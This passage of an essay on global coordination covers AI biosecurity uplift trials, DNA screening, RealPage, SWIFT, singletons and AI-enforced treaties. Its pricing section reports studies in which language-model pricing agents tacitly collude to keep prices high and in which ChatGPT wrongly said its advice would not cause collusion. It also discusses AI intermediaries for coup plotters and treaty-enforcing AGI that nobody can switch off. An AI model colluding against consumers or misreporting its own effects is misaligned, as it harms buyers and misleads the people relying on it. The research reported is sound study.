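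Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people with AI usually got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

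AI helped much more with work on a computer. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered difficult biology questions 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them very well.

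One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can learn from text. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that this was only part of the explanation. They reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks for one task and found that only 29 of the 56 people with AI who had seemed to plan the work correctly had used a workable plan. Twelve people carried out the work, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41 per cent. Many of those without a workable plan had followed bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials might find a larger effect.

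*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor safeguard. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations now also test how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out by itself.

These results do not show that the world has reached anything like Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. The 2025 trial gave participants a laboratory and materials and set them separate, sometimes simplified tasks, yet more than nine in ten failed. But the models in both experiments are well over a year old, and far more capable ones have replaced them. Bostrom's argument depends on how many people could cause a disaster if they wanted to, and better models seem more likely to raise that number than to lower it.

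### Friendly worlds and antidotes

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the more comfortable view the "friendly world hypothesis". It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen assumed this for most of his life but has come to doubt it. He thinks which view is right depends on whether there are cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe, which he calls "recipes for ruin".

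Such a recipe could exist for a long time without anyone suspecting it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires would not burn there, so its inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole landscape alight. They could have inferred very little about this danger from their long history without fires. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry.

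Nielsen finds the Panopticon repellent, but asks whether people could design surveillance that protected their liberty, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's, with mathematical proofs where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged by how little designers have tried. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and their operators have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives. He is also surprised that companies such as Apple and Google have done relatively little harm with what they know about people, though this is less reassuring than it sounds because neither company can imprison anyone. Nielsen offers a direction for research rather than a design. Any guarantee would have to bind later governments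 that might want to remove it.

Another critic, Maxwell Tabarrok, rejects the remedy altogether in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. He defends political liberty and rapid technological progress even assuming that black balls exist. He argues that many dangerous inventions have antidotes and that a free society will find them sooner. Strict control of laboratories might prevent bioterrorism, but so might cheap vaccines and better protective equipment.

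Tabarrok uses Bostrom's urn to argue that drawing many balls at once is safer than drawing them one at a time. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which one is black and one is its antidote. If people draw one at a time, the antidote comes out before the black ball half the time. If they draw ten at a time, there is a 1 in 11 chance that both come out together, so the chance of having the antidote in time rises to about 55 per cent. The argument is correct, but the gain is small unless people draw a large part of the urn at once.

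Faster progress could help more if people have some time to find an antidote after the danger appears. If a black ball brings a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe each year and the antidote takes 20 years, civilisation has a 54 per cent chance of surviving until then, compared with 74 per cent if the antidote takes ten years. But faster progress would not help against a danger that leaves only days to respond, and Bostrom warns that some dangers may never have an adequate defence.

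Tabarrok's objections to a world surveillance state are harder to answer. Governments have caused many of the deadliest events in history by killing or starving their own people. A global government that needed to stay in power for ever would have reasons to crush dissent, hold back inventions that might weaken it, and develop dangerous weapons for its own use. A government that can solve a problem also may not want to. Many states, for example, subsidise fossil fuels. One reader of the essay replied that Tabarrok had overstated Bostrom's position, and the correction is fair. Bostrom says every state would need surveillance or equally reliable safeguards, but only in the scenario where a single malicious act could kill billions. Tabarrok's doubts about what a global government would do still apply in that scenario.

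### Screening DNA orders

A narrower approach is to control access to the materials and services that a particular weapon would need. Bostrom recommends starting with such measures, though he warns that they protect against only some dangers and perhaps only for a time. One example he gives is synthetic DNA, which laboratories can order from specialised companies or make on their own machines. He would rather have a few closely monitored companies supply it than let anyone buy a machine.

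Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check who the customer is and whether the order matches anything dangerous. Until recently, screening in the United States was voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that carry out both checks. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the policy will take effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency in charge had enough money for the job.

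The policy does not bind laboratories abroad or researchers without federal funding, and it covers only new machines. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological threats, calls on Congress to close the gap for researchers without federal funding and notes that a suitable text already exists.

Screening of nucleic acid synthesis might spread to other countries without a treaty signed by 195 countries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if the United States made screening a condition of selling to its market, foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep their American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening efforts. But market pressure has little effect on a supplier that doesn't want American business.

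Campaigners for screening do not expect everyone to comply soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Almost a fifth of suppliers could still sell without full screening if these goals were met, so another goal is to keep would-be attackers from knowing which ones they are. This secrecy makes incomplete compliance more useful, because an attacker who has to guess may well choose a supplier that screens.

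AI could also strengthen the defence. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that hides a watermark in AI-designed proteins to help suppliers judge whether an order is safe. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that such defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as the threats.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for a pandemic. These measures would save lives whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate, and a country could adopt them without any other country's agreement.

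## Price-fixing software and the SWIFT payment network

Some kinds of coordination leave outsiders worse off, unlike vaccines, which protect people who had no part in arranging them. Competing shops, for example, each cut prices to win customers, and they all earn less than if they had kept prices high. If they coordinate to keep prices high, their customers pay more. A shared tool can also give whoever controls it power over its users. Banks in Iran and Russia, for example, lost access to SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions.

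### How prices stay high without an agreement

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. Under ordinary competition, each firm charges 1.47 and earns about 22 per period. If one company owned both firms, it would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 41, because it takes many of the rival's customers. But if the rival responds by charging 1.47 from then on, the first firm will earn 22 in every later period instead of 34. The cut is then worthwhile only if the firm values profit in each period less than about 39 per cent as much as the same profit one period earlier.

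So both firms can keep charging 1.92 without communicating, as long as each can see the other's prices and expects retaliation for undercutting them. American law bans agreements to fix prices but generally doesn't ban high prices that rivals arrive at separately, so customers may have no grounds to sue.

Fish and her coauthors tested whether AI would do this by having a separate language model set each firm's prices for 300 periods. The models could see both firms' recent prices and their own firm's sales and profits, and their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told them to avoid price wars or that the rival was also a machine, and they could communicate only through prices. GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average, 22 per cent above the competitive price.

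GPT-4 charged less when its instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, though its prices were still above the competitive level. Adding that early profit was better than late profit should have made retaliation less of a deterrent, and so lowered prices, but they hardly changed. The models also wrote more about price wars, perhaps because the instruction had drawn attention to the future.

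To test whether such remarks affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to points in earlier runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. A shopkeeper would have trouble predicting this by asking the model. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether its pricing advice would lead to collusion, it answered that it would not.

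Real competitors differ more than these two firms did. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. They instructed "patient" agents to care about long-term profits.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
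| Two patient agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and an older kind of learning algorithm that kept adapting | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers usually weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers took longer than two to settle on prices but ended up charging even more. High prices did not last when there were five sellers.

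How a firm sets up its pricing agent also affects whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines a market where the products were identical and the cheapest seller took every customer. Most older pricing algorithms end up pricing near cost under these conditions. Language models that set a new price every period after reading the full price history kept prices high. Models that revised their prices only occasionally, from summaries of past results, drifted towards the competitive level when they faced copies of themselves. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices.

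### Rental software in court

RealPage, the largest American supplier of rent-setting software for apartment buildings, sold its software to landlords competing for the same tenants. In 2022 ProPublica reported legal experts' concerns that this could produce cartel-like behaviour. The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024.

The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes an alleged scheme in which each landlord signed a separate contract with RealPage. The software collected confidential records from landlords, including rental applications, new leases and expected vacancies, and used them to recommend rents to competing landlords. Rules called "guardrails" overrode the software's usual calculations in ways that tended to push rents up. Some of the alleged coordination took place outside the software, at RealPage's user meetings, where competing landlords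 discussed pricing.

This arrangement looks uncomfortably like structured transparency. Landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, and its software gave each of them a recommended rent without revealing their rivals' leases. An AI mediator that receives both sides' confidential information before proposing a deal would work in much the same way. This design protects participants from one another, but not outsiders such as the tenants, who had no say in what the software calculated.

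RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025. With limited exceptions, its software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and do not come from current leases. It must let landlords reject its recommendations, and any limits on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. A court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

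Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the government's case against sharing information. The support is indirect because they hid past prices from one seller, while the settlement keeps rivals' private records from every landlord. Landlords can still see advertised rents, and the models in Fish and her coauthors' experiment kept prices high without private information about their rivals.

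Nine states are continuing their own case against RealPage, and a court has refused to dismiss it (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2 October 2026). Another court has approved settlements of tenants' claims against RealPage and many landlords (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The settlements compensate tenants but do not establish how much the software raised rents, and the defendants deny wrongdoing. A separate case brought by the District of Columbia was set for a jury trial in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

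### Watching and cutting off banks

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions rather than the money itself. Banks use it because a shared network is much simpler than separate arrangements. Linking 10,000 banks directly to one another would take about 50 million secure connections, while linking each of them to one hub takes 10,000.

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that economic networks tend to grow such hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub can use it against others by watching what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or by cutting an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). Scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected networks to develop several hubs and make countries depend on one another, so that one-sided power would fade.

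Farrell and Newman add that a government needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. They compare bank messaging with the internet, where the United States can watch other countries by making American companies hand over information, but has no comparable means of making those companies cut a country off.

The United States has used SWIFT in both ways. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it used SWIFT's data to find organisations funding terrorists. In 2012, according to Lawfare, the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks as part of their campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. These measures were separate from the UN sanctions that snapback later restored.

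In November 2018, after the United States had left the Iran nuclear deal, SWIFT again suspended some Iranian banks, although European governments wanted to preserve trade with Iran. Farrell and Newman say that the United States and its allies can cut countries off from bank messaging as long as they agree, but in this case American pressure was apparently enough. The United States had threatened penalties even against foreign companies with no presence on its territory, and the French finance minister complained that it was not the world's "economic policeman".

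Europe and the United States agreed to sanction Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the European Union barred SWIFT from serving seven Russian banks. It initially spared Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank because European countries were paying for Russian energy through them. Sberbank lost access in June. A government that cuts off a trading partner also cuts off its own companies from that partner, which limits how freely it can use a chokepoint.

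Countries that fear exclusion have tried to build alternatives. Russia began its own messaging system after Western politicians talked of cutting it off in 2014, and China launched a system for international payments in its own currency in 2015. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to help European firms trade with Iran without sending money across the border. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023.

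A new network is not much use until many banks join. If 500 of 10,000 banks join, it connects only about one in 400 possible pairs of banks. A bank may also stay away because it fears American penalties regardless of which system carries its messages. A government that runs the new hub also gains the same opportunity to watch and exclude users.

### Collusion, coups and defence-favoured design

Forethought's warning about collusion and coups applies particularly to confidential tools. Small cliques with clear interests already organise more easily than large groups, and tyrants have long tried to stop their subjects from making connections.

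Plotters face a coordination problem too. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each officer the plotters approach has a 5 per cent chance of reporting them. The chance that nobody does is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent, so most such plots would leak. A confidential AI intermediary could ask each officer privately whether they would join if enough others did, and reveal no names until enough had said yes. An officer who reported the question would have few names to give. An escrow contract uses the same idea when it holds governments' contributions to a common cause until enough governments have paid.

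Forethought still wants people to develop some of these tools. It thinks good coordination may be close to necessary for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI safely, and that the same tools could help the rest of society organise against cartels and coups. It also expects others to build them anyway, with less care and for fewer users. People in a race often make this argument, and it justifies building early only if the careful developers influence what comes later. Forethought also calls for more analysis of which versions, if any, are reliably good.

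It calls the versions worth building "defence-favoured", meaning that developers choose designs that are hard to turn against other people. One example is "charter tech", software that looks for weaknesses in constitutions, company charters and treaties. If only a few people had it, they could exploit the weaknesses they found. Forethought thinks it could be very beneficial if access were wide and its workings were transparent, since others could then find and repair the same weaknesses.

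These conditions need more detail for pricing software. Wide access among landlords was part of the problem with RealPage, because the more of them used it, the fewer independent prices a tenant could find. Tenants would have needed something comparable, such as AI delegates that bargained for thousands of them together. Forethought acknowledges that wealthy users may benefit first by default, because the tools could be expensive to run. Transparency can also help a cartel if it lets sellers see immediately when a competitor cuts its price. Tenants would benefit more if a regulator could see the software's records than if every landlord could.

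Privacy presents a similar difficulty. An AI system that introduces people with compatible aims has to know what they want. Governments and companies can use that information for surveillance if it is widely available, but complete privacy lets criminals use the system to find each other. Forethought suggests filters on who can see which information, but says it isn't sure how best to solve the problem. Someone would have to set those filters, just as someone has to hold the keys to locks on AI chips.

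### Would decentralised designs help?

A decentralised system has no single operator that a government can order to exclude a user, so such a system would have helped the Iranian banks. But it can still develop a controlling centre. Farrell and Newman chose finance and the internet as cases partly because people often regarded both as decentralised, yet both had hubs that the United States could use.

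Decentralisation does even less to prevent collusion. The pricing agents that Fish and her coauthors tested kept prices high even though they had no common operator or private channel. With RealPage, prosecutors could at least sue a single company and seek to have a monitor placed there. If the landlords had jointly run the same software on a ledger that nobody controlled, prosecutors would have had to pursue each landlord separately.

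Having several independent systems may help more than having no system in charge. Keppo and colleagues found weaker collusion when sellers used different kinds of algorithm, and they suggest that competition policy should encourage this variety. If two rival governments each controlled a large payment network, neither could isolate a bank that belonged to both, though each could still read the messages on its own network. This arrangement would also have protected Iran's banks in 2012, when SWIFT cut them off as part of an effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

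## Whether agreements among many actors can last

The long-run argument for a singleton is that competition can eventually change who the competitors are and what they want. Even if independent states kept every treaty and never fought again, they and their descendants would still compete for wealth and territory. The eventual winners might be people or machines that hardly anyone alive today would choose as successors.

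### Competition that nobody chose

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count, because the parties chose it. Nor does competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election.

Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers took up farming, moved away or died. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

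*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition could eliminate conscious minds. Suppose people can copy their minds into computers and later trade separate mental abilities. A copied mind might rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, then one for making decisions about its own life. Minds that insisted on doing everything themselves would be less efficient, and competitors would gradually replace them. The resulting economy might be very productive but contain no conscious being to enjoy what it produced. In a milder version, the workers are still conscious, but competition has eliminated those who spend time on jokes, games or love.

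Populations could grow faster than economies, though modern life may make this seem less likely than it is. Economies have long grown faster than populations because most people don't try to have as many children as possible, and children take years to grow up. Copied minds could double their numbers in days. If they doubled every week while the economy doubled every year, after ten weeks there would be about 1,000 times as many minds sharing an economy only 14 per cent larger, and average income would have fallen by about 99.9 per cent.

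Perhaps music and humour would survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts that this is a reliable safeguard, because other ways to prove one's worth may take fewer resources, just as lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches.

A group can also fall behind without getting poorer. Suppose one society spends part of its income on art and leisure and grows by 2 per cent a year, while a neighbour that starts equally rich spends nothing on them and grows by 3 per cent. After 500 years the first society is about 20,000 times richer than it was, but it has less than 1 per cent of their combined wealth. It could still live very well if the neighbour left it alone.

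Bostrom doesn't predict any of these outcomes, but he argues that nobody has good grounds for assuming that evolution will keep producing things worth having. He thinks that if evolution would lead to a terrible outcome by default, people could avoid it only by controlling their own evolution, which would require a singleton.

### Races that a deal can stop and races that it can't

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes competition among colonists who travel from star to star, building up resources at each one and launching more ships. Whoever reaches a star first keeps it, since it would be very hard to enforce property rights against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Some colonists care more about speed than others. After enough generations, those at the frontier are descendants of the ones who kept up, whatever the first colonists wanted. Hanson finds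 that the frontier moves at the highest speed anyone can sustain. Each colony there launches many ships, but on average only one survives to found another colony.

This result requires colonists with varied or changeable values, colonies free to act on them, and enough time for the fastest to take over. *Space races* questions whether there would be enough generations. If ships can cross enormous distances in one journey, few generations pass between the first launch and the last star, so selection has less chance to change the colonists. A patient group might also race as hard as anyone until it was safe from its rivals, and only then use its stars for what it valued. Hanson (2008) himself writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

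In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how much coordination could achieve. He distinguished two problems that people often confuse. In one, such as an ordinary arms race or a space race that wastes resources, all the competitors would prefer to slow down together. They need a deal and a way to keep it, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help.

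The harder problem arises when one competitor's values are themselves an advantage. Usually a group with good values can copy its rivals' methods. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people can gather resources the same way as someone who wants to fill it with paperclips, and behave differently only at the end. Carlsmith's exception is a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Even the paperclip-maker would find that wasteful, because they want to turn the galaxy into paperclips.

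In Fearon's model, rivals can find a settlement because fighting leaves them worse off overall. But if a locust values destruction more than the other side minds it, the bargaining range is empty. No treaty would appeal to the locust, and better mediators or inspections would not change that. Other actors would have to stop locusts from arising or from growing powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require this, but he finds it frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

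It is unclear how much locusts would take. One reader of Carlsmith's published talk put the chance that defence would have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy only about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith adds that a world of locusts might still have some value, because they would need to be highly intelligent to win, and consciousness might come with intelligence.

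### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants to go.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let independent actors agree on such bans and enforce them together.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each society ignore its competitors, because falling behind would no longer put it in danger.

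Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, coordinated in the 1970s to avoid overfishing. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved over by one every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules without help from any outside authority.

Assadi suggests the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as an example of defensive advantage. Farmers had replaced people like them on the continents but could not reach remote islands until ships improved, so the sea protected the islanders' way of life without any agreement.

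If an evolutionary future is inevitable unless at least one of these three conditions holds, it is at least as likely as all three failing. Suppose someone thinks a world government has an even chance of arising, that coordination has an even chance if it doesn't, and that defence has an even chance if both fail. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 12.5 per cent, assuming that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. Raising each chance to 80 per cent lowers the minimum to 0.8 per cent. Assadi uses the calculation to show how confident people would have to be to dismiss the danger, and doesn't defend any particular numbers.

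### New powers and new terms

Coordination without a world government would have to survive the arrival of new powers. Unlike the fishers of Alanya, who could limit the number of licences, states can't control how many actors may one day matter. Assadi gives the example of an observer in the year 600 asking whether one state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Persian and Byzantine empires, and the observer would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

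Digital minds could make newcomers far more common. If an agreement gave every member an equal share of some resource, a member that could copy itself would have a reason to make a hundred copies and apply for membership for each. If the agreement fixed the shares permanently, newcomers would get nothing and would have little reason to respect it.

A settlement can also undermine itself by making one side stronger. In the running example, A and B split a prize 60 to 40 because A would win a war with probability 0.6. If holding the 60 makes A strong enough to win with probability 0.7, it can soon demand 70, and holding 70 may make it stronger still. Assadi considers such demands a basic difficulty for any agreement between states.

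Rivals might try to prevent violations of an agreement by jointly building "treaty bots", robots designed to enforce it on their own. But each side would have to be sure the other had not sabotaged the design. A 2015 programming contest run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative showed how hard this could be. Contestants had to write warhead-inspection code that looked sound to expert readers but contained a hidden way to cheat. The code was supposed to compare an object with a real warhead and report only whether they matched. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Stricter programming languages might have prevented this trick but would not rule out all deception.

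Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a much stronger way to make agreements last, using AGI, meaning AI that can do almost all human work. Two countries would train an AGI to understand their treaty and aim to enforce it. All the military and police machines in both countries would obey the treaty and consult this AGI in disputes. The countries would keep copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from its goals. Each government would need to understand the AGI's inner workings well enough to trust it, which nobody can do today.

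If defence were easier than attack, actors would need agreements much less, but that advantage may not last. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways around them. Distance may be more dependable, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another. Strong defences would still not keep out ideas, and Carlsmith notes that some values may be easier to spread than others.

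Defences also protect only what each society already has. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. If defenders could then hold those systems for ever, whoever was most powerful in the first years of settlement could end up owning most of the galaxy. Well-defended societies at peace might therefore need to agree on how to divide the stars before anyone set out.

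### Does coordination only postpone central rule?

Independent powers have to keep solving these problems, because a permanent singleton has to form only once to end their independence. Suppose a world of many powers has a 10 per cent chance each century of becoming a singleton, and singletons never end. The chance that one has formed is then 65 per cent after ten centuries and over 99 per cent after fifty, so on this view even excellent coordination only delays central rule.

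The conclusion depends on singletons being permanent. If one were as likely to collapse in any given century as to form, the world would spend about half its time under one in the long run. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that a world government might eventually dissolve into competing states. Even a million years of world government would be a tiny part of the time before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Coordination postpones central rule, which might itself only postpone competition.

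Agreements can be useful without lasting for ever. One with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But if its members can replace it before anyone gains a decisive lead, a series of short agreements may be as effective as one very durable treaty.

Each agreement might make the next one easier. Members that waste less on conflict can spend more on inspections, defences and early warning of new dangers, and outsiders then have more reason to join. Honest and fair actors could gain a competitive advantage because others would want to deal with them. This would answer part of Carlsmith's worry, but it would give little protection against a member so far ahead that it no longer needs partners.

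A delay also gives people time to learn. To choose a good long-run future, they would have to foresee the distant effects of their actions far better than they can now. Groups with very different aims could make this choice without a single decision-maker if they could see large dangers coming and agree to prevent the ones nobody wanted.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends explicitly temporary commitments for questions that people don't yet know how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space. The founders of the international satellite network Intelsat, for example, signed interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join. This fits Fearon's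 argument that governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer.

Temporary promises might also help governments slow AI. Forethought expects most leaders, including those in Washington and Beijing, to dislike an economy that doubles every six months, since people in power have a lot to lose from a new world order. The United States could pledge to build only a certain amount of new power generation each year and see whether China did the same. Software would be harder to include, because laws limiting its progress would be difficult to enforce and one side might hope to get far ahead before the other found out.

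### When a treaty becomes a singleton

If these agreements succeed, last indefinitely and cover the whole world, they might amount to a singleton after all. Bostrom's definition is broad enough to include a self-enforcing moral code or values that everyone shares.

If every arrangement that solves the world's coordination problems counts as a singleton, then only a singleton can solve them, and Bostrom's hypothesis that life from Earth will eventually form one looks almost true by definition.

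The hypothesis still excludes some futures. Hanson's colonists never form a singleton, because nobody can restrain those at the frontier. A thousand well-defended societies that ignored one another would not be one either. Separate treaties on missiles, pandemics and space might each work without forming a system that could control the world's major features. So a coordinated world is a singleton by definition only if its coordination is both very effective and very broad.

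The boundary between a single government and strong coordination among several is unclear even in ordinary politics. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or several between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation loosely joined its members. A similar confederation of the whole world could count as either a world government or strong coordination. Four practical differences would matter more than the name to the people living under it.

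| | World dictatorship | Universal moral code | Treaty enforced by AI | ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can change the rules** | The ruler | Its followers, if enough change together | Whoever the treaty names, possibly nobody | Both governments |
| **Can members leave?** | No | Only at great cost | Not if enforcement works | Yes, on six months' notice |
| **What the rules cover** | Anything the ruler chooses | Anything the code prescribes | Whatever the parties agreed | Missile defences |
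| **What a bad rule can damage** | Everything | Everyone's way of life | Everything the treaty covers | One part of an arms race |

A code of conduct may be hard to change without a ruler. Suppose followers give preferential treatment only to people who follow the same version. The old version is worth 10 to each person if everyone follows it, and a better one would be worth 12. A reformer who switches alone gets almost nothing. If the benefits rise in proportion to the number of followers, switching benefits a person only once about 45 per cent of people have switched. Everyone could want the new version and still be stuck with the old one. Coordination technologies might help, for example by recording promises to switch that take effect only when enough people have signed.

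Leaving is harder to allow. If any member can quit and grow faster than the others, the competition the agreement was meant to stop will start again. An agreement that prevents an evolutionary future therefore has to limit leaving in some way. The limit could be narrow, forbidding locust-like expansion but leaving members free to choose their own laws, economies and religions. A questioner at Carlsmith's talk suggested something like this. Carlsmith answered that it would help if only a few kinds of values had to be kept from becoming too powerful, but that people would have to examine the other ways good values might lose.

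Narrow rules also limit the damage from a mistake. If ten independent societies each have a 10 per cent chance of going badly wrong, on average one of them will. The chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, so there will almost certainly be good societies left to help the others or take in their people. If all ten live under the same rules, there may be a 10 per cent chance that they all go wrong at once. A treaty that governed only weapons would keep most of the benefits of having independent societies, unless the body that controlled the weapons used them to control everything else.

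### Agreements that nobody can end

Rules have usually changed because rulers died, their successors disagreed with them, or new inventions and foreign rivals upset their plans. Forethought argues that advanced AI could weaken all these causes. AI systems don't age, and people could design new minds, or even their own children, to approve of the existing order. A dictator might not need to spy on citizens designed never to want to rebel. Once society had discovered nearly everything it could, new technology would no longer disrupt it.

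*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret it. A treaty has one advantage over a dictator's decree, in that at least two parties had to accept it. But people born later would have had no say, and neither would countries too weak to take part in the talks.

Solving Fearon's commitment problem has a drawback. If one party's promise to another is unbreakable, it will still bind them both after they discover that they divided the wrong thing or left out someone who mattered.

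A lasting order can begin with temporary rules. Forethought describes leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, but who use those years to secure it for the next 20, and those 20 to secure it for the next 40. It calls the point at which this becomes possible "lock-in escape velocity". Treaty members could do the same by making each renewal a little harder to refuse, perhaps without ever deciding to make the treaty permanent.

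Forethought wants major new laws and institutions to end unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. An AI enforcing such an agreement would have to comply with its own expiry as strictly as it enforced the other terms.

Expiry dates also have drawbacks. If an arms agreement lapses while one side is ahead, that side can demand better terms for renewing it, and the commitment problem returns. Giving rules different lifetimes might be safer. A ban on weapons that could end civilisation might stay in force unless a large majority voted to repeal it, while rules on the rights of AI systems might come up for renewal every 20 years. An expiry date on the ownership of stars might have little effect, because a group with unbeatable defences could refuse to give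 its stars back.

Calendar time may also be the wrong measure of how long a law should last. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. If machines did a century's worth of thinking every year, they would do 2,000 years' worth before a 20-year law first came up for renewal.
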